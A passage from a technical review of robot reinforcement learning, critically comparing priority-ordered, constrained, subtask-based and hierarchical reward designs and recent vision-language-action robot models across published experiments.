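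The plain sum was again unlikely to keep the agent out of the obstacle. Ignoring discounting, two steps inside the obstacle lower the sum about as much as four extra steps on the way to the top, so an agent that maximises the sum will cut through whenever going round adds more than four steps. With a weight of 20 on the obstacle, going round would be better unless it took at least 80 extra steps, which is unlikely on such a small map.

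The baselines built on SAC and PPO use a penalty instead of a weighted sum of the two returns. An agent can avoid the obstacle in many ways, but the penalty favours the one the agent learned first. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from heading for the top even where there is no risk of collision.

The version with a penalty of 100 is the most informative baseline. Each forbidden action lowers the total reward as much as 20 steps spent away from the top, so going around the obstacle was probably the best policy under this reward too. If so, the weight was large enough, and the agent failed because of how it learned. PSQD blocks the forbidden actions, so the agent doesn't have to learn about the obstacle a second time from penalties. That would be a good reason to use PSQD even if the designer has no strict priority in mind.

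PSQD also needed tuning, since only two of the eight slack values tried in this task worked for both subtasks. Equal tuning for the weighted sum would have meant trying eight weights. The success criterion also reflects the priority order, because any collision counts as a failure. A designer who would accept an occasional collision to save time might prefer one of the baselines.

### Priorities against limits on cost

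Skalse and colleagues compared priority methods with constrained ones. The priority methods were LDQN, lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network, and LA2C and LPPO, which adjust the policy directly. The constrained methods were RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC. RCPO limits the average cost, AproPO keeps both cost and reward within set ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost.

The tests used three environments, none with an arm or a legged robot. In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost outside a safe region. In GridNav, an agent crosses a grid with unsafe squares, and a random push moves it on 10% of steps. Intersection is the driving task described earlier. Each method had ten training runs in each environment.

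| Environment | RCPO's limit on cost | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe | 10 | All quite safe except VaR_AC | Among the safe methods, LDQN highest, then RCPO and AproPO, then LA2C and LPPO |
| GridNav | 5 | LDQN safest, AproPO poor, the rest similar | LA2C and LPPO highest, VaR_AC fairly high, RCPO and AproPO low, LDQN none |
| Intersection | 1 | All about as bad as acting at random | LA2C and RCPO highest |

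Neither family of methods is clearly better. Skalse and colleagues say their methods "generally compare favourably". That seems fair for GridNav but less so for CartSafe, where two of their three methods earned the least reward among the safe methods.

In GridNav, LDQN mostly stayed around its starting square. The random pushes add some risk to any trip past unsafe squares, so staying put may be what a strict priority on safety requires. In that case, LDQN followed its specification best, even though it earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO were slightly less safe but reached the goal, and most designers would probably prefer them.

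RCPO's cost limits make the safety results hard to compare. The priority methods had to minimize cost, whereas RCPO was allowed a cost of up to 10 in CartSafe and 5 in GridNav. If it used its whole allowance, it would look less safe despite meeting the limit. In Intersection, each collision adds 1 to the cost, so a car that crashed once in every run would still meet RCPO's limit. A limit of 0.01 would have been a better test of whether a constraint can make the car drive safely.

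Some of the differences come from learning rather than from the specification. In CartSafe, a policy can earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region, so a perfect learner would have done both with either kind of specification. LA2C and LPPO stayed inside the region but earned little, while LDQN earned more but sometimes left it.

LDQN's slack also varied between environments, from 5% of the best Q-value in GridNav and Intersection to 0.1% in CartSafe. Skalse and colleagues separately tested six fixed slacks from 0 to 1 in CartSafe and found that performance changed fairly gradually. LDQN therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of slack there than PSQD is in its navigation task.

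### How the score picks the winner

Qiu and colleagues compared their method, LPPG-RL, with two earlier priority methods, LPPO and LPA, the latter from 2024. A simulated agent on a small map had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle, reach a green goal and reach a red goal, in decreasing order of importance. The table gives average returns over ten million-step training runs. An agent that never leaves the map scores 100 for staying on it, and one that never enters the obstacle scores 0 for avoiding it. The third row shows LPPG-RL without its random choice of how many subtasks to include in each update.

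| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Green goal | Red goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 98 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| LPPO | 100 | −10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG-RL without random choice | 98 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG-RL | 96 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only LPPG-RL completed all four subtasks by Qiu and colleagues' criteria. It was also the only method to complete every subtask when they swapped the two goals and when they removed the red goal. In the single-goal test, LPPG-RL scored only 427 for reaching the goal, while the other methods scored over 700 but had not learned to avoid the obstacle.

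Other ways of scoring the same table produce different winners. A strict priority order puts LPPO first because it has the highest score for staying on the map. That is a poor reason to choose it, since the gaps in that column are small and LPPO's agent hits the obstacle. With a slack of 5 for staying on the map, LPPO is ruled out by its obstacle score, and LPA comes first because it does better than LPPG-RL on the green goal. LPPG-RL wins only if the slack on the green goal is at least 44. Adding up all four columns puts LPPO first again, with 1,225 to LPPG-RL's 1,142.

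The verdict in favour of LPPG-RL therefore assumes a generous slack as well as an order, even though the method uses no slack by default. The verdict is still reasonable, because LPA's results for the red goal varied widely, with a standard deviation of 604. But LPPG-RL's score of 96 for the most important subtask is not perfect either, and could mean, for instance, that 8% of runs left the map halfway through. Qiu and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to remaining randomness in the agent's actions.

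The LPPG-RL paper attributes LPA's failures to thresholds that are difficult to set without prior knowledge, and LPPO's to settings that sometimes require a systematic search. Such a search might have changed the results, so the experiment is better evidence that LPPG-RL works with little tuning than that it would beat well-tuned competitors. The rewards also had to be designed with some care. Once the agent has reached a goal, it keeps receiving that goal's reward wherever it goes. Otherwise it would have had to stay at the green goal, because leaving for the red one would have lowered its return on a more important subtask.

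LPPG-RL's speed advantage over general-purpose solvers almost disappeared with 50 goals, when it took 686 milliseconds to calculate the direction of an update and the fastest solver took 702. These times compare ways of doing this calculation within LPPG-RL, so they don't show that LPPG-RL trains faster than LPA or LPPO.

### A humanoid with default weights

Qiu and colleagues also compared LPPG-RL with a weighted sum on a standard simulated humanoid with 17 controlled joints. The priority order was to stay upright, then move forward, then save effort. The weighted-sum baseline used the PPO algorithm and the simulator's default weights. Both methods trained for seven million steps with five random seeds.

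| | Weighted sum | LPPG-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying upright | 571 | 543 |
| Reward for moving forward | 62 | 108 |
| Cost of effort | 27 | 16 |
| Total reported | 620 | 624 |

Judged by the priority order, the weighted sum did slightly better because it scored higher on staying upright. Both this difference and the difference in totals are small compared with the variation between seeds. The averages in the table add up to 606 and 635, which don't quite match the reported totals. LPPG-RL's clearer gains are in forward movement and effort.

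Neither method produced a humanoid that could keep walking. The robot receives a reward of 5 for every step it stays upright, which implies that runs lasted about 114 steps on average with the weighted sum and 109 with LPPG-RL, while a standard run can last 1,000. The robot moved at about 0.8 metres per second with LPPG-RL and about 0.4 with the weighted sum. Because both robots soon fell, this comparison provides little evidence about which specification is better for walking.

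Qiu and colleagues call the weighted-sum policy "fine-tuned", but also write that the default weights are suboptimal and that forward movement should count for more. Raising that weight and retraining would have been an obvious way to check whether the priorities caused the improvement.

### Constraints on real legged robots

All these agents ran only in simulation, but constraints have also been tested on hardware. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking policies for six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They then ran the policies on two real four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah.

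Their reward has only three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and changing the joint commands smoothly. Five earlier walking controllers they list used 6 to 14 terms. Eleven constraints specify the rest of the desired behavior. Some limit how often something may happen, and others limit an average. The table shows six of them for Raibo.

| Constraint | Limit | Result in simulation |
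|---|---|---|
| Joints outside their allowed range | at most 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Contact with anything but the feet | at most 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Feet out of step with the planned gait | at most 25% | 16% |
| Sliding speed of feet on the ground | at most 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| Height of the foot at the top of its swing | at least 7 cm | 11 cm |
| Body velocity in directions not commanded | at most 0.35 | 0.32 |

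These limits have physical meanings, unlike reward weights, but a limit of 2.5% would still allow the robot's body to touch the ground for 1.5 seconds of every minute.

The constraints also separate requirements that would affect one another in a weighted sum. When Kim and colleagues doubled the weight on torque or on smoothness, the robot improved on that term and still met all eleven constraints. The researchers could change the gait from a trot to a bound, or make the robot crawl under an obstacle, by changing only the constraints.

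Using constraints reduced tuning but didn't eliminate it. Of the three reward weights, only the one on torque changed between robots. The software first adjusted it for the robot's mass, but five of the six robots other than Raibo then needed a further correction by hand, from a fifth of Raibo's value to six times that value. Limits on foot height and body height depended on the robot's size. For Atlas, the engineers chose the range of the hip joints after watching videos of the robot, and they based two of the velocity limits on training logs. The designer specifies three weights and eleven constraints, more items than in most of the older rewards, but tuning takes less work because each item needs fewer rounds of trial and error.

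The learning algorithm has its own settings, which control how steeply the penalty rises near a limit and how far the limits relax early in training. Kim and colleagues tried four alternative combinations, and with two of them the unwanted body velocity ended at 0.44 or 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. An engineer therefore still has to check whether the trained policy meets its constraints.

The physical robots walked on stairs, leaves, loose planks and a moving cart without using cameras. Raibo ran at 2 metres per second on grass and climbed slippery slopes of about 32° at 1 metre per second, roughly twice the speed reported in earlier work. In 25 minutes of outdoor data, its joints exceeded their position, speed and torque limits 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, all well below 2.5%. The robot's sensors can't directly measure most of the other constraints, so the evidence for those comes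 from simulation.

To compare constraints with a weighted sum, Kim and colleagues wrote a 12-term reward and laboriously tuned it on Raibo. This baseline received far more tuning than the weighted sums in the priority studies. They then applied both approaches to ANYmal C, a robot twice as heavy with different legs, keeping all the weights the same except for an automatic torque adjustment. Kim and colleagues conclude that constraints carry over to new robots more easily than rewards alone. The test is appropriate for that claim, but it doesn't show which approach would produce better walking if an engineer retuned both for the new robot. It also doesn't test priorities, because the constraints are unordered.

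## Subtask sequences tested against a single reward

A sequence of subtasks can help a robot in three ways, and many experiments change all three at once. The task of grasping a peg, inserting it and wiping the table shows how they differ:

- Exploration becomes easier if the robot practises insertion with the peg already in its hand, because it finds the hole sooner.
- Supervision increases if the robot gets feedback on each subtask. After a good grasp and a failed insertion, a reward for the finished task is zero, but a reward for grasping still has something to teach.
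- The statement of the goal becomes clearer if the robot has a record of the current subtask. Without one, it may have no way to determine whether it should wipe the table or stop.

### Reward machines on a simulated runner

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested reward machines on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six joints. In the shuttling task mentioned earlier, it had 1,000 steps to complete as many laps as possible. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty for using large forces.

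All the learners used the same basic algorithm, DDPG. The plain version received the machine's state as an extra input, so it had the same statement of the goal as the others. After 30 million steps, it did no better than chance. CRM, which stores each step as experience for every machine state, averaged nine laps over 20 runs. HRM, which trains a separate option for each transition, overshot the turns and averaged about six.

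CRM's advantage over plain DDPG comes mainly from supervision. When the robot passes one point on its way to the other, CRM also gives it the reward it would have received if the machine had been in the state where that point was the target. The robot hasn't explored anything new, although a better policy will later collect better data. CRM also multiplies the batch size by the number of machine states, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

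In a second task, the robot had to reach a distant point, with four markers along the way and a reward of 1,000 only at the end. HRM got there in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and needed about 120 in some runs. Storing extra copies of a step helps little here, because none of them earns the large reward until the robot reaches the end. HRM rewards the robot at every marker, which both makes exploration easier and adds supervision, so this task doesn't separate these two effects. Toro Icarte and colleagues also designed the task to suit HRM, since the quickest way to each marker is close to the quickest way to the end.

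### Training one subtask at a time

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, start from a written specification, such as "reach the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, and always avoid the obstacle". Their software turns it into a graph in which each node is a region to reach and each edge is a subtask. Their method, DIRL, then repeats three steps until it has a route to a final region:

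1. It picks the region that the robot can reach most reliably with the policies learned so far.
2. It trains a new policy for each subtask that starts there.
3. It runs each new policy to estimate its probability of success p, and gives the subtask a cost of −log p.

Adding the costs along a route is equivalent to multiplying the success probabilities. Two subtasks with success rates of 90% and 80% cost about 0.11 and 0.22, and their total of 0.33 corresponds to a success rate of 72%. Each policy trains from the states in which the previous ones actually end, so if the grasp tilts the peg, the insertion policy trains with a tilted peg.

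In a simulated building with 16 rooms, DIRL learned all five specifications, each longer than the last, and the number of steps it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. None of the other methods got beyond the second specification. DIRL also learned to make a simulated arm approach a block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a target, which the other methods failed to do.

The other methods failed for different reasons. TLTL learned a single policy without memory, which can't do most of these tasks however long it trains. That failure has to do with how the goal is stated. SPECTRL is the closest match to a single reward because it converts the same specification into one shaped reward and, unlike TLTL, keeps track of progress. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute its failure to learning the whole task as one problem without planning a route.

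DIRL also requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has already seen, and this may explain much of its success. Suppose random movement completes each of four subtasks in one attempt out of ten. A robot that always starts from the beginning needs 10,000 attempts on average to complete all four, while one that can restart where its last success ended needs about 40. Starting partway through the task was enough for Popov's brick-stacking arm, so a single-reward learner with the same restarts would have been a useful comparison. A real robot can't jump to an earlier state, so Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest using the policies it has already learned to get there.

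### Practising subtasks for the sake of one goal

Subtasks can also help a robot during training without being part of the specification. In *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018), a simulated Jaco arm had to stack one block on another. The reward was 1 while the top block rested on the other and touched neither the robot nor the ground, and 0 otherwise. The arm also had 13 auxiliary subtasks, such as touching or moving a block, each with its own policy and simple reward.

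A scheduler chose which policy controlled the arm and could switch once, halfway through each run. All the policies learned from all the data. The table compares versions of this method with DDPG, over five training runs each.

| Learner | Trains on the auxiliary subtasks | Carries them out | Result on stacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | no | no | never learned |
| No scheduler | yes | no | learned late and unreliably |
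| Random scheduler | yes | yes | learned reliably |
| Learned scheduler | yes | yes | learned reliably and faster |

The two middle rows come close to isolating the effect of exploration. Both learners train on the same auxiliary rewards, but only one deliberately touches and moves the blocks, which leaves the arm in positions from which stacking is easier to discover. The gap between DDPG and the learner without a scheduler suggests that training on the auxiliary rewards also helps, although those two differ in other parts of the algorithm as well.

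A learned order mattered more in a longer task, in which the arm had to put two blocks into a box with a lid. With the random scheduler, the arm got only one block into the box, while with the learned one it got both in. The arm learned a useful order for the auxiliary subtasks, without being given one, from how often each choice led to the main reward.

On a real arm, the method learned to lift a block in about ten hours and then succeeded in all of about 50 tests. Riedmiller and colleagues made this feasible by replacing nine joint commands with four simpler ones. They ran no baseline on the real arm, so the comparison comes only from simulation. There, stacking took about 5,000 runs of 18 seconds on each of 36 arms, or about 900 hours of simulated robot time.

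The final stacking policy maximises only the reward for stacking. A badly measured auxiliary subtask can therefore waste training time, but it doesn't change what counts as success. Popov's staged rewards didn't have this advantage.

### Why hierarchy helped

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied the same question more systematically. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, or push a small block to a target in one of two layouts.

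Their main hierarchical method, HIRO, has two policies. The upper policy learns from the task reward and chooses a position for the robot to reach every ten steps. The lower policy earns reward for getting close to that position. HIRO did well on these tasks, but *flat* learners, which have no levels, made almost no progress in ten million steps.

Nachum and colleagues first varied how long each chosen position lasted, separately for training and collecting data. In training, any length above one step was enough. When collecting data, longer periods tended to work better on three of the four tasks, but even a robot that chose a new position at every step often made some progress. So the length of the upper policy's decisions couldn't explain the whole gap.

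They then trained a flat policy alongside the hierarchical one, using 70% data from its own runs and 30% from the hierarchical robot's. If choosing positions made the learning itself easier, the flat policy should have lagged behind even with good data. But it did about as well as the hierarchical policy on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor.

The flat policy needed *multi-step rewards* to match the hierarchy. The usual update of a Q-function uses one actual reward and an estimate of the rewards that follow. A three-step update adds up three actual rewards before estimating the rest, so information about success spreads back through a run faster. But a flat learner that had multi-step rewards and only its own data still failed.

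The last test gave flat learners better exploration without any hierarchy. Nachum and colleagues tried two methods:

- In *Explore & Exploit*, one policy maximises the task reward and another walks to random positions. The software switches between them at random, favouring the first 80% of the time.
- In *Switching Ensemble*, five policies all maximise the task reward, and the software picks one at random to control the robot for a while.

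Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the harder block-pushing task, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the task with the obstacle. Both usually worked much better when a policy kept control for several steps. A random walk shows why, since a robot that picks a new direction at each of 100 steps typically ends up about 10 step lengths from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it ends up about 32 step lengths away.

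These experiments are good evidence that hierarchy helped mainly through exploration in these four tasks, but they don't show that designers can do without subtasks. The researchers chose positions on the floor as useful goals, and Explore & Exploit relies on that choice as much as HIRO does. Both flat methods also use several separate policies, and merging their networks hurt their performance. Nachum and colleagues add that hierarchy may help a robot reuse skills in new tasks, but they didn't test this.

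The task reward was also the same throughout, so the study did not test whether subtasks state a goal more clearly. The robot could observe everything relevant in its current state. In such problems a flat policy can be optimal, because the robot needs no record of its progress.

### Subtask instructions in language

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to motion. These models learn largely by imitating recordings of people controlling robots remotely. A robot that only imitates doesn't explore, so any help it gets from subtasks must come from supervision or a clearer statement of the goal.

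*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, splits the work between two models. A high-level model receives the camera images and a request such as "can you make me a vegetarian sandwich?" and writes a short command, such as "pick up one slice of bread". A low-level model receives that command instead of the request, along with the images and joint positions, and produces the motion. The high-level model writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks.

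To train the low-level model, people divided recorded demonstrations into skills of one to three seconds and labelled each one. For the high-level model, a separate vision-language model used the images and labels to generate requests that could have led to each skill. For "pick up the lettuce", it might produce "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

The robots cleared tables, made sandwiches and fetched groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged what share of the commands fitted the request and the scene, and what share of the objects ended up in the right place. Three comparisons separate the possible benefits:

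| Change to the system | What happened | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the high-level model and train the flat model on the invented requests too | The robot often cleared everything when asked for only some items | A clearer statement of the current goal |
| Keep both models but remove the invented requests from training | The robot ignored corrections and added forbidden ingredients | Supervision |
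| Replace the high-level model with a human expert | The low-level model worked almost flawlessly | Whether the choice of commands limits performance |

The comparison with the flat model is the most relevant because both systems learned from the same invented requests. However, the split system had two networks of about three billion parameters each, while the flat model had only one, so some of the split system's advantage may come from size. The command scores are also less reliable for the flat model because it writes no commands, and the evaluator had to infer its intention from its movements. The split system also placed a larger share of objects correctly, a measure that doesn't depend on inferring intention.

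Splitting a task into subtasks isn't enough if the commands are poor. When GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, wrote the commands, it sometimes produced nonsense such as "pick up bermuda triangle". Hi Robot's commands were on average over 40% more accurate than GPT-4o's. The test requests deliberately differed from the robot's usual behavior, for example by asking it to clear away only the trash. Shi and colleagues say the high-level step is unnecessary for simple, familiar tasks.

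The high-level model chooses each command based on the current images and what the user has said. This makes it responsive, like a reactive behaviour tree, but it keeps no record of completed commands, so it would fail at the peg task with the invisible dust.

### One model for both levels

Physical Intelligence's next system, *π0.5* (2025), uses one network for both levels. Given a command such as "clean the bedroom", the network first writes a subtask, such as "pick up pillow", and then produces the motion for it. People labelled the subtasks in every robot recording that contained more than one. Experts also guided the robot through household jobs one instruction at a time, which provided examples of good subtask sequences.

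The robot put away dishes, laundry and other items in three real homes it had never seen. Each job took about two to five minutes, and the developers report consistent success over ten trials per job. These results show that the combined system works in unfamiliar homes, but they don't isolate the effect of the subtasks. Learning to predict subtask labels may improve the network's scene understanding even if it never outputs a subtask while running.

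A test that separates the two would train one network with subtask labels, then run it with and without written subtasks. The training would be identical, so any difference would come from stating the current subtask. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes a model that can either write the current step and add it to the instruction before choosing a motion, or act directly on the original instruction.

*Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind's page about its newest robot model, describes a system that plans long sequences of steps, explains its approach while it moves and accepts corrections in everyday language. The company unveiled the model in late July 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026). The page's claims are about the complete product. Measuring what the planning contributes would require running the same robot with the planning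 switched off.

### Learning from one success signal

Physical Intelligence has also improved a VLA with reinforcement learning, without a separate reward for each subtask. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) have the robot attempt a whole job, such as folding laundry or assembling a box. They label each attempt by its outcome, and people can take over mid-attempt to correct a mistake.

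A single label for an attempt that lasts minutes gives little information about which movements were good. The researchers therefore train a second network to estimate how many steps remain until success, a form of learned progress reward. If the estimate falls from 100 to 80 over ten steps, the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate, so the actions in between have an *advantage* of +10. If the robot instead drops the box and the estimate rises to 150 over those ten steps, the advantage is −60.

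The VLA then trains on all the recorded actions, with an extra input that marks whether each one had a high advantage. When the robot runs, the engineers set this input to "high" so that the model produces the kind of action that led to faster progress. This method gives the model feedback within an attempt without anyone having to define where one subtask ends and the next begins.

On some of the hardest jobs, the method more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failure rate. If throughput counts successful jobs per hour, most of the gain must have come from speed. Cutting failures from 20% to 10%, for example, raises successes by only an eighth, so doubling throughput would also require each attempt to be about 1.8 times as fast. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

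These figures are for the complete method, so they don't separate the effect of the success signal from that of the human corrections, which are additional supervision. They also don't compare the signal with rewards for separate subtasks. They do show that a designer can improve a robot's performance on a long task without writing subtask rewards, provided the robot already succeeds some of the time. Amin and colleagues started from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, which had largely solved the exploration problem. An untrained robot would hardly ever assemble a box by chance, so its success signal would be as uninformative as the stacking reward was for the arm that used DDPG.
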